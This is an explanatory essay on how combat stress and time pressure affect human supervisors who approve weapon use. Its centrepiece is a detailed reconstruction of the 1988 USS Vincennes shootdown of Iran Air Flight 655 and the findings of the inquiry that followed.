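# How acute combat stress and time pressure affect human approval of weapon use

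## What a supervisor approves, and what counts as stress

Most armed forces want a person, the supervisor, to authorize a weapon system's attacks or at least be able to stop them, even when the system finds the target, tracks it and proposes the attack. The supervisor may be the captain of a warship, the officer in charge of a missile battery, or a commander at a headquarters who works through a list of proposed strikes. Supervisors approve an engagement by authorizing it, or by letting it proceed while they can still stop it. They often have minutes or seconds to decide, and in air defense missiles may be flying toward them as they do. Psychologists and military investigators have studied for decades how such conditions affect attention, judgment and readiness to fire. Their findings bear on how effective human approval is as a safeguard.

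### The supervisor's task

On a warship, the work takes place in the combat information center (CIC), where the crew tracks contacts and controls weapons. A contact is any object the sensors have picked up, such as an airliner, a fighter or a drone. An approval has four steps: the supervisor notices the contact, checks the reports about it, weighs the alternatives, and authorizes or refuses the engagement. The supervisor can miss a contact because the screen is crowded. Checking means finding out whether the reported speed, height, course and radio replies agree, and where each report came from. The alternatives to firing include sending a radio warning, turning away, and waiting for a better look, all of which take time. The last step may take a second and depends on the other three, but it is usually the only one outsiders mean by human approval.

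The steps can follow one another very quickly. When the Houthi militia in Yemen began firing at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023, the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it, according to Task & Purpose. In that time they also had to determine whether it was coming toward them.

Targeting on land follows the same four steps with different material. The supervisor often starts from a nomination, a target that a machine proposes, and the reports are images, intercepted messages and database entries that may be out of date. Usually no missile is heading for the supervisor's own position, so the time pressure comes more from the pace at which proposals arrive. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that proposals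 may arrive faster than people can check them.

### Approving a shot and vetoing one

Some arrangements require a supervisor's approval before any weapon fires. Under others, which navies call command by negation or command by veto, a subordinate or a machine goes ahead unless the supervisor objects. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article by Australian naval writers, traces the practice to radar and guided weapons. Radar produced more information than a captain could use on the bridge, so the US Navy created the combat information center (CIC) to collect it. Aircraft and missiles then sped up the fighting so much that no captain could stay available and informed around the clock. Captains began to let trained warfare officers carry out pre-planned responses while the captain was present or reachable on a communication circuit. The officer may assume the captain's approval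 unless the captain countermands the action, but the captain remains accountable. Navies use the method mainly for defense, where a delay of seconds can matter. For a Tomahawk cruise missile strike, the ship's commanding officer never delegates the authority.

The same scheme applies to machines. On Australia's Hobart-class destroyers, which carry the American Aegis combat system, a person programs in advance what kind of threat the system should respond to. Depending on the settings, Aegis then either fires unless someone intervenes or waits for a human to act before it can launch a missile. Breaking Defense (2026) uses the common labels "on the loop" when a person can intervene and "in the loop" when a person must approve each significant action. It notes that people still use the vocabulary of military autonomy loosely. Such systems are not new. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists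 the Phalanx gun, Aegis and the Patriot missile system among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

If a supervisor overlooks a contact or freezes, a weapon whose every shot must be approved does not fire, and the ship may take a hit it could have prevented, whereas a weapon the supervisor can only veto fires anyway, and the lapse counts as approval. The veto arrangement moves part of the decision to an earlier, calmer moment, when someone sets the rules. But forces tend to switch to it when the supervisor has the least time to use the veto. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the planned US missile shield Golden Dome, has said that its control can be fully "human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift toward automation as the threat accelerates. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) examines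 this plan.

### Stressors, acute stress and time pressure

A stressor is an outside condition that strains a person, such as threat, noise, little time or high stakes. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a stressor that a person judges to be more than they can cope with. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) defines it in much the same way, but *Stress and Performance* (Kavanagh, 2005), a review for the research institute RAND, uses "stress" only for the bodily response. Fatigue is a separate condition, a loss of capacity that builds up over hours or days of work or missed sleep and lifts only with rest.

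Time pressure means having less time than the task needs, or believing so. It can occur without any danger, as in an exam. The decision window is the time between learning of a possible threat and the last moment at which acting or refusing still matters. Commander Justin Smith of the destroyer USS Mason described one in a 2024 interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, which Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* reproduces. His ship could detect an anti-ship ballistic missile one to two minutes out, and he had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide. At about 3,000 miles an hour, the speed Vice Admiral Brad Cooper gave in the same program, the missile travels between 7 and 13 miles in those seconds. Whether such a window creates time pressure depends on the task. Fifteen seconds may be enough to confirm a drilled response to an obvious missile, but far too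 little to find out who is flying an aircraft that does not answer the radio.

People speak of "combat stress" as one thing, but it bundles together several stressors that experimenters have to produce separately, and with uneven success.

Threat to oneself is the hardest kind of stress to reproduce in a laboratory, because no ethics board will let a researcher put volunteers in mortal danger. Researchers use pain or embarrassment instead. To cause pain, they may have people hold a hand in ice water. To cause embarrassment, a standard procedure is the Trier Social Stress Test, in which volunteers perform in front of a panel of stern judges. This threatens the volunteers' social standing, which may distort the choices under study. *No Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* raises the possibility that people under such scrutiny behave in whatever way looks better.

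Noise is easier to control, because the experimenter plays it at a set volume, steadily or in bursts. But loud noise can drown out a spoken report, and missing a report for that reason is not necessarily a sign of stress.

Experimenters can create time pressure with just a clock. Participants in the experiment in *Attentional and Behavioral Disengagement as Coping Responses to Technostress and Financial Stress* had three minutes for a card-choosing task, with a countdown in view. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, by Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025), 40 volunteers did subtractions in a brain scanner while the computer kept resetting the time limit to less than each person's average response time, so that nobody could catch up.

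Experiments usually create high stakes with money. Volunteers in the study by Mulay and colleagues earned an average of 9.83 euros, of which 5 were guaranteed. Those stakes are far lower than the risk of killing strangers by mistake or losing one's ship by hesitating.

Even careful experiments often combine several sources of stress. In the scanner study, the stressful condition had tighter deadlines, harder sums, harsher feedback and an on-screen bar showing the person's performance. Correct answers fell from 77.5% in the control condition to 49.7%, but we can't tell how much of that fall was due to the tighter deadlines.

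### Why the same event strains one person and not another

The definition of acute stress includes a person's judgment that a demand exceeds their means of coping. This judgment is called appraisal, an idea the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman set out in 1984. A person assesses what is at stake and what they can do about it, and the strain depends on both assessments. Either assessment can be unconscious or wrong, and either can change as events unfold.

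When an interviewer asked Smith whether 9 to 15 seconds was really a lot of time, he agreed that it seemed very short, then pointed to his crew's proficiency. A captain with an inexperienced crew and the same missile on the screen would face the same stressor but probably feel much more stress. Kavanagh's review lists other factors that raise or lower the stress response, including a person's general anxiety, advance information about what to expect, and training.

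Investigators therefore cannot infer a crew's stress from the event alone. If they know that a ship was under fire, they know the stressors, but they still have to establish how strained a particular crew member was, and often the only evidence is what that person remembers.

### What the body does, and when

The body responds to stress in two phases. In the fast phase, which starts immediately, the sympathetic nervous system readies the body for action by releasing adrenaline and noradrenaline. The heart speeds up, blood pressure rises, the pupils widen and alertness increases. In the slow phase, hormones carry a signal from a region at the base of the brain to the pituitary gland and then to the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. Cortisol takes at least several minutes to begin rising, as *Acute Stress Alters Auditory Selective Attention in Humans Independent of HPA* explains, so it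 cannot affect the brain before then. Mulay and colleagues put its peak at roughly 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins.

A captain who has four minutes to deal with a sudden threat therefore decides almost entirely in the adrenaline phase. Most laboratory work on stress and risky choice has tested people at the cortisol peak. In *Bayesian decision-making under stress-preserved weighting of prior and likelihood information*, for example, the task began twenty minutes after the stressor, and according to its discussion section, the study could have missed an effect confined to the adrenaline phase.

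*Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner* (Bendahan, Goette and colleagues, 2016) found that the effect of stress on risk-taking depended on whether people chose among lotteries immediately after a stressful experience or 20 or 45 minutes after it began. Mulay and colleagues tested people straight after the stress and found slightly more caution, with the risky option chosen 37.1% of the time, against 40.9% after the control task. An earlier pooled analysis of many studies had found more risk-taking under stress. The difference may come from timing, or from the risky and safe options in Mulay and colleagues' scanner study being worth the same on average. Neither result applies easily to a CIC, where firing and holding fire both carry risk.

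Not every combat decision is a fast-phase decision. Task & Purpose describes a ten-hour stretch in which the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles. By the later contacts in an action like that, a crew may well have both high cortisol from the earlier ones and a fresh surge of adrenaline. A single laboratory stressor does not reproduce this combination.

### The inverted-U curve

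Military writing on stress often includes a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Performance is poor at low arousal (roughly, how keyed up a person is), best at moderate arousal and poor again at high arousal. The usual citation is Yerkes and Dodson's *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation* (1908), a study in which they trained forty mice.

Each mouse had to choose between a white box and a black one, and got an electric shock if it began to enter the black one. It had ten tries every morning until it had chosen correctly for three days running, and the experimenters counted how many tries it needed before the errors stopped. They varied the strength of the shock, and made the task easy, medium or difficult by changing the difference in brightness between the boxes. Two to four mice trained under each combination of shock and difficulty.

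On the medium task, mice learned fastest with a moderate shock of about 300 units on the experimenters' scale. On the difficult task, the best strength was lower, at 195 units. On the easy task, learning got faster all the way up to 420 units, the strongest shock Yerkes and Dodson thought safe to use, apart from one irregularity that they attributed to the small number of animals. The original finding was therefore that the harder the discrimination, the lower the strength beyond which stronger shocks slow learning.

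Later writers dropped that part. In the 1950s, the psychologist Donald Hebb and others drew a single curve without reference to the mice. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) trace how that curve came to carry Yerkes and Dodson's name in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*. Kavanagh's review repeats the simplified version and misidentifies the mice as rats. Experiments with rats in the 1950s did reproduce the fuller pattern. So did the computer model of vision in *Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing*, which performed best at high arousal on easy tasks and at medium arousal on difficult ones.

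Even the correct version is little help in predicting how a particular crew will perform. Using it requires knowing how aroused the crew was, which nobody has a scale to measure, and how difficult the task was for them. Diamond and colleagues admit that difficulty is subjective and very hard to define objectively. A task that baffles one team can be easy for another that has drilled it. The four steps of a single approval may also differ in difficulty, so the same arousal could improve noticing but impair weighing. Without those facts, the curve can be made to fit any outcome afterward, by attributing good performance to moderate arousal and bad performance to too much or too little.

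The mice were also shocked only when they chose wrongly, so the shock was a penalty for error, whereas a missile arrives whether or not the captain has made a mistake. And the mice were learning something new, while a crew is supposed to be carrying out what it already knows. A passing remark in the 1908 paper is arguably closer to the supervisor's problem than the curve is. Under strong shocks the mice chose just as quickly as under weak ones, but with less care and "less deliberation and certainty."

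### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers cannot randomly assign crews to real combat, so the evidence comes from inquiries, simulators and laboratory tasks.

Inquiries examine real combat decisions. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, investigators could compare the crew's recollections with data recorded by the ship's systems. But inquiries follow disasters, and crews who held their fire against a similar contact under similar strain are seldom investigated, so there are few cases to compare with the failures. Everyone involved in an inquiry also already knows the outcome. The causes are hard to separate as well. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet, the command investigation pointed to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Deciding how much stress contributed in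 such a case is a matter of judgment.

In a simulator, experimenters can put real crews at realistic consoles, know what every contact is, and run the same scenario many times. But the crews know that nobody will die. They also know that they are in an air-defense exercise and expect something hostile to appear eventually, which may make them more inclined to see a contact as hostile.

Laboratory tasks allow proper control, but they usually involve students, small sums of money and choices that only loosely resemble a weapons decision. Even with this control, similar studies can produce conflicting results. Sarmiento and colleagues point to a set of studies that all used the Trier Social Stress Test and measured risk-taking with the same game, in which players pump up a virtual balloon for money and lose it if the balloon bursts. Some found that stress made people take fewer risks, others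 found that it made them take more, and one found no difference.

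## The USS Vincennes and the findings of its inquiry

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The ship's captain, Will Rogers III, approved firing because he believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward his ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, and his findings make up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, attached endorsements that approved the findings and added their own opinions. Both thought Rogers had acted correctly on the information he had, but they disagreed about how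 much it mattered that some of it was false.

Few combat decisions have left such a detailed record. Aegis, the ship's combat system, stored each contact's position, speed, height and radio replies, along with the buttons that many operators pressed. But Dotterway (1992) points out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, that nobody taped the crew's conversations on the internal voice circuits. The investigators also could not recover what Rogers and his air-warfare officer did at their own consoles. They could time the aircraft's movements to within about a second, but they had to rely on memory for much of what people said and looked at.

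### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking each other's shipping, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake. American commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. In the weeks before July 3, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the military, and intelligence officers warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend. Crews had standing guidance to label every contact coming out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy."

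That morning, Iranian gunboats fired in the direction of the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at about 10:13 local time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule.

| Local time | What the ship's systems recorded | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Contact at 47 nautical miles and 900 feet | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
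| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A sailor announces a military code and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The air-warfare officer reports an inbound F-14 and gets the task force commander's consent to engage at 20 miles, after a warning; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
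| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | From about 15 miles, a petty officer reports that the contact is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers heard about a possible threat about four minutes before the decision, or three minutes and forty seconds by Fogarty's figure. Crist thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft approached the ten-mile mark. Rogers had reasons to treat that distance as a limit, because his missiles were less likely to hit a target inside ten miles and Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from as far away as 13 miles.

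### How an airliner became an F-14

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both send Mode III replies, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III reply, code 6760, from takeoff until the missile hit. But at 10:20 the identification supervisor, the sailor who identified contacts, saw a Mode II reply with code 1100 on a separate indicator at his console. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

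Fogarty had a plausible explanation for this reading. The indicator queried one area at a time, and the operator had to move that area by hand. The supervisor had selected the contact as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The indicator kept querying the airfield while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply. The reply appeared once, and Aegis never attached it to the airliner.

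Several people came close to correcting the mistake. The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule when the contact first appeared, but he missed the flight. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this in *The Fog of War* to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. After the F-14 announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept others informed about the air picture, queried the contact again and got only Mode III. About a minute later, an officer who had watched the contact climb slowly past 8,000 feet jumped up and told Rogers and the air-warfare officer "possible COMAIR," meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the CIC questioned the F-14 label. Psychologists have studied this kind of early commitment in many other settings.

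None of these checks could have shown for certain that the aircraft was civilian. Iranian military aircraft had been sending all kinds of transponder replies and sometimes flew along the airline routes. The crew should have expected a Mode III reply from an airliner, but an F-14 could have sent one too.

The crew identified the aircraft themselves. The common claim that they overruled a civilian identification by Aegis is wrong. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators could not tell how big a contact was. Aegis held a steadily climbing track with a Mode III reply, which was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that it was one. The only identifications in the system were those the crew had entered, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14.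 After that, the large screen displayed the crew's guess next to the measured course and speed.

### What the captain was attending to

Rogers regarded the gunboats as the most immediate danger and kept his large display on them throughout. When a shell stuck in the forward gun at 10:20, the ship had to swing around to bring the after gun to bear. It turned at 30 knots with 30 degrees of rudder and heeled so far that books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft about 60 miles away had meanwhile turned toward the ship, and the crew suspected it of passing targeting information to an attacker. Rogers was also directing the Montgomery and, by then, a second frigate, USS Sides.

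Rogers left the air picture, under command by negation, to the air-warfare officer beside him, who had served on the ship for five years. In the last minute and forty seconds, that officer told Rogers as fact that the aircraft had left the airway, was speeding up and was descending toward the ship. He had heard this from petty officers on the internal circuit, who were by then shouting. Crist wrote that a quick look at the readout on the console in front of the officer would have shown that the altitude was increasing. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything," because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

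Rogers had already shown some restraint. At 20 miles he had permission to fire, and his air-warfare officer asked him to do so. He waited because the ship had not detected the radar emissions that an attacking F-14 would probably give off, although their absence was inconclusive because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The aircraft was covering about six miles a minute, so waiting until it reached ten miles gave him roughly another minute and a half. The air-warfare officer could have found out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending by checking its height twice, half a minute apart, but he did not.

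While he waited, Rogers ordered the crew to point a fire-control radar at the contact. A fighter can detect such a radar and may turn away, whereas an airliner normally has no receiver for it and will stay on course. The air-warfare officer recalled that the aircraft seemed to veer toward the Montgomery after the order, but its recorded course barely changed. The recorded button presses suggest that no radar was assigned to the aircraft until after Rogers had turned the firing key, so a pilot may have had nothing to react to.

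The unanswered radio warnings weighed heavily against the aircraft, but they were weaker evidence than the crew supposed. Cox counts seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. The Navy had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the international frequency either, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two control centers. Even if they had heard a warning, they might not have known it was for them, because the ship addressed an "unknown aircraft" by course, speed and position.

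### Explaining the report of a descent

The tactical information coordinator reported correct altitudes until the contact was about 15 miles away. He then began to report that it was descending, eventually at 1,000 feet per mile, although Flight 655 was climbing throughout. He testified that he used every gap on the circuit to keep the people fighting the gunboats from forgetting about the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that he first reported a descent 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

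A few of the crew remembered the descent starting at 20 miles or farther out. Several recalled a height of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch, when the aircraft was at nearly 13,000. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. The ship's written report that evening put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots. The height figure was therefore shared within hours, so the later agreement among witnesses is poor evidence of what any of them saw before the launch.

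The simplest explanation in the U.S. Department of Defense report is that range was mistaken for altitude. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or that he mixed up the two figures on his own display. The coordinator's testimony fits this explanation well, since he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was ten miles away. Someone who read the range as thousands of feet would report an altitude that dropped by 1,000 feet with every mile the aircraft came closer. Such a mistake does not require extreme stress, although stress would make it more likely and harder to notice.

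Fogarty also asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps because he could not reconcile the testimony with the tapes. They reached Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed, too late to question witnesses there. Drawing on their advice, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role." They offered the term "scenario fulfillment" for misperceiving new information so that it fits the situation a person already believes they are in. On this account, the coordinator was so sure he was tracking an attacking F-14 that he saw or reported the descent such an attack would involve.

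The idea explains why the crew's error made the aircraft seem to be attacking, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody measured the crew's stress during the engagement, and the experts already knew about the mistake when they set out to explain it. An ordinary misreading of two columns of numbers would have produced the same evidence.

In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, Roberts (1992), a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes what followed this cautious opinion. Three months after the shootdown, five psychologists who had read the report and its endorsements testified to a congressional panel on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They concluded that errors of judgment under intense stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Congress then funded a research program on tactical decisions under stress, and the program's publications cited the Vincennes as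 an example of the problem.

Roberts also reprints a passage that Rogers had published from a medical team's report on the crew. The team called it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people at separate displays would all misperceive the data in the same way. Roberts treats this team as the one that advised Fogarty, but that is doubtful because Fogarty signed his report on July 28 and the team she describes left on August 7 after three days with the crew.

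The objection holds only if the five people made their mistakes separately. Crowe doubted that the other watchstanders who supported the coordinator had reached their conclusion independently. One of the operators who spoke of a drop in altitude said he had heard it reported, and his console had no altitude readout. If one insistent person on the shared circuit was wrong, the others could have adopted the error after hearing it.

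Rogers favors a different explanation, which Dotterway develops from interviews with him. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474. USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft as 4131, and the linked computers merged the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 was soon reassigned to a US Navy A-6 attack jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. When the airliner was at about 20 miles, Rogers says, he asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the old number and read out the A-6's movements instead of the airliner's. Cox accepts this version.

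Some hard evidence supports the theory that the crew mistook an A-6's data for the airliner's because track number 4474 had been reused. The tapes show that a fire-control operator selected track 4474 for five seconds during the minute after 10:22, and that it was at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, when its true speed was about 380. Confusion with the A-6 would explain this error better than any other proposed cause. In his report, Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that has no bearing on the reuse of 4474.

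Much of Dotterway's statistical case, however, doesn't show whether anyone in the CIC repeated the single reading for 4474 aloud. She plots the airliner's recorded heights against its distance and finds an almost perfect straight line, except for that reading. This confirms that the reading belonged to another aircraft, which nobody disputes. The Fogarty report has no testimony from the operator about what he saw, and a descent is hard to spot in five seconds.

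The timing is a bigger problem. According to the tapes, 4474 dropped out of the system about forty seconds after the operator selected it, so it was gone by roughly 10:23:45, when the inquiry says the reports of a descent began. A wrong answer about 4474 could have made the crew think the contact was descending, but the coordinator could not have been reading his running reports from the A-6. It seems most likely that those reports came from someone who was already certain he was watching an F-14 and confused range with height, but there is no voice recording to settle the question.

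### Crowe and Crist on whether the errors mattered

Crowe went through the mistakes one by one and found none of them critical. Without the F-14 identification, he argued, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile," and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Without the Mode II reading, Rogers still could not have ruled out an attack, because an attacker may send a civilian code or none. Even with the correct height, the aircraft would have remained a threat, since it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet and nine miles away. Crowe gave most weight to the fact that the ship was fighting Iranian boats while an aircraft from a military airfield flew straight at it and ignored its warnings. In his view, Rogers was entitled to connect the two until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came."

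Crist also approved the decision to fire, but he was much more critical of how information had reached the captain. He wrote that the air-warfare officer's last report, of a rapid descent directly toward the ship, "may have been pivotal." Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, sided with Crowe. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that Carlucci told journalists the mistakes had not been critical. Carlucci also had a letter of censure to one officer withdrawn.

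Crowe had a point that the decision was already well advanced. The air-warfare officer had announced the plan to fire at 20 miles while the ship was still getting correct altitudes. Rogers testified that the reported descent was only one piece of information among many.

Yet Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because a piece of evidence was missing, and the report of a descent was the most important new evidence to reach him before he fired. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. Fogarty also listed altitude among the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Crowe himself wanted senior officers to confirm reports of this kind in future, particularly when they arrive just as a captain is about to fire, which suggests that he thought they could affect the decision. Crist's "may have been" is about as strong a claim as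 the evidence supports, since a captain who heard that the contact was climbing could still have decided that it was too close.

### Causes from before the last minutes

Rogers had reorganized the CIC before reaching the Gulf. Normally the anti-air warfare coordinator, at a console with the other air-defense operators, would have managed the air picture. Rogers gave that job to the air-warfare officer at his side, who also had to describe the air and surface battle to the task force commander by radio. An inexperienced officer who had learned the coordinator's job on board sat at the coordinator's console. Fogarty thought the radio work had made it harder for the air-warfare officer to judge the contact himself, and Crist thought the new arrangement had removed a double check.

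The recorded button presses suggest that the coordinator at that console was struggling. The missile operator asked more than twenty times for a radar to be assigned, but the coordinator had not completed the steps to authorize it. When the system prompted him to select a weapon, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and he found the right one only after Rogers had turned the key. According to Fogarty, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, saw him as a weak leader and took on the leadership role himself, and everyone accepted the petty officer's reports. The internal circuit was meant for a handful of coordinators, but so many others had joined it that the sound degraded and the crew had to switch to another circuit.

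Dotterway describes this as a shortage of negative feedback, meaning checks that push a system back when it starts to go wrong. In her diagram of the incident, events nearly always reinforce one another, and Roberts, her principal advisor, counts only one corrective loop. Dotterway concludes that stress mattered less than the first diagnosis suggested. But the two explanations are compatible, because people under strain make more mistakes, and an organization with few checks lets more of those mistakes reach the captain.

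The crew of USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, interpreted the same contact differently. The ship's captain, Commander David Carlson, told the inquiry that he had judged it not to be a threat because it was not going to pass close to his ship, it gave off no suspicious emissions, and he considered the F-14 a poor weapon against ships. Two of his sailors thought it was a regular airline flight and recalled telling a senior watch officer, who did not remember hearing them. According to Cox, Carlson had concluded that it was an airliner but did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes's more advanced radar gave its crew a better picture.

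The comparison is an imperfect test of what stress did. Carlson was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not coming straight at him, so a mistake would have been less dangerous for him than it appeared to be for Rogers. Still, his crew's reading shows that people with ordinary Navy equipment could identify the aircraft correctly in the minutes available.

Some critics put the decisive mistakes earlier in the morning. Cox writes that Rogers had taken his ship 50 miles from its assigned station, that a superior ordered him back, and that he turned around again when his helicopter reported coming under fire. Rogers pursued the boats into Iranian waters, which Cox considers a violation of standing orders. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly, and those rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. The public version of the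 report left out the entry into Iranian waters, and Crowe had told the press that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. In 1992 the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles accused the Navy of covering up for an overeager captain and a panicked crew. Cox does not go that far, but he mentions film shot on board that shows confusion, shouting and cheering.

If these critics are right, the captain's choices helped create the time pressure that his defenders cite to excuse him. Crowe's account begins when the ship was already in a fight and the aircraft was already on its way. If the captain had stayed on station, he would not have been in that situation.

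### What the inquiry recommended

Fogarty's most concrete proposals concerned equipment. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show an aircraft's altitude, so they had to read it from a small numerical readout on a console. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screens, and to find a way for the transponder indicator to follow a selected contact automatically. Crowe and Carlucci had visited a mock-up of the CIC and found it hard to pick out the vital data. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and he did not want the captain to have to look back and forth between displays.

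Fogarty recommended that the Navy study how stress affects people on ships as complex as the Vincennes, and look into a psychological profile for those who serve on them. Crist added that battle simulations should measure how well people perform when overloaded. Fogarty also asked for psychological help for the crew, in case they developed post-traumatic stress.

Fogarty also recommended strengthening the anti-air warfare coordinator's position and freeing the air-warfare officer from radio duty whenever a ship split its command between air and surface battles. He proposed that crews train in scenarios that include airliners, for example by having some target drones in missile exercises fly like commercial flights and send civilian codes. He saw no need to change the rules of engagement, but Crist undertook to correct the guidance that had told crews to label every contact from Iran an assumed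 enemy.

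## How threat and noise narrow attention to displays

The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes had the airliner's altitude on a readout in front of him, but he relied on what petty officers were shouting. A common explanation for lapses like his is attentional narrowing, in which people under stress take in fewer sources of information, usually neglecting those that seem less important. This matters for approvals because evidence that a contact is harmless may come from a source that seems unimportant at the time. The evidence for narrowing comes mostly from laboratory tasks, and researchers disagree about what determines which sources people neglect.

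### Narrowing and its look-alikes

In most of these experiments, attention narrows but the field of view doesn't shrink, so the common term "tunnel vision" is misleading. In 1958 the psychologist A. E. Bursill had volunteers work at a central task in extreme heat and humidity while watching for signals at the edge of their view. They missed more of those signals than in normal conditions, but not when he emphasized that the signals were important. In a 1969 experiment by Cornsweet, volunteers made better use of a cue at the edge of their view when the central signal it announced came with an electric shock. They could still see the cue, and they attended to it because it had become useful.

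Fixation on one task also differs from narrowed attention. A captain can stay with a surface battle too long while still taking in a dozen facts about it. Someone who switches between tasks on time can still judge each contact by its course alone, which is narrowing without fixation.

Calm people also miss things in plain sight. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the viewers who were counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. People also miss changes that happen while something briefly interrupts their view, so a supervisor who looks from an altitude readout to the main picture and back may not notice that the number has changed. A missed readout is therefore weak evidence of stress. To show that strain narrows attention, a researcher has to compare people under strain with people doing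 the same task under less strain.

### Easterbrook's argument

The theory behind most of this research comes from Easterbrook's *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (1959), which reviewed about sixty earlier studies of hungry rats, typists, telegraph operators and others to explain why emotion sometimes improves performance and sometimes ruins it. A cue is any piece of information that guides action. Easterbrook called a cue peripheral if it was only occasionally or partially relevant, wherever it appeared. Later experimenters blurred this meaning with the spatial one by placing the less important signals at the edge of the view.

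He argued that rising arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses, and that irrelevant cues drop out first. Suppose a task requires four cues and a relaxed person uses ten. As arousal cuts the ten to four, six distractions disappear and performance improves. If arousal keeps rising and cuts the four to three, the person loses a cue the task requires, and performance falls. On a task that requires only two cues, performance would keep improving until two were left. Simple tasks should therefore tolerate more arousal than complex ones, which is the pattern Yerkes and Dodson found in mice.

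Identifying an aircraft is a complex task by this standard. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimate that a naval officer with complete data would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and its intent. Two or three are not enough, because threatening and harmless aircraft overlap in speed, height and even radar type. If Easterbrook was right, performance on such a task should start to decline at fairly modest arousal.

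But the theory assumes that people already know which cues are irrelevant. That is reasonable for a typist but much less so for a supervisor trying to identify a contact, because how much the contact's altitude matters depends partly on what the contact is.

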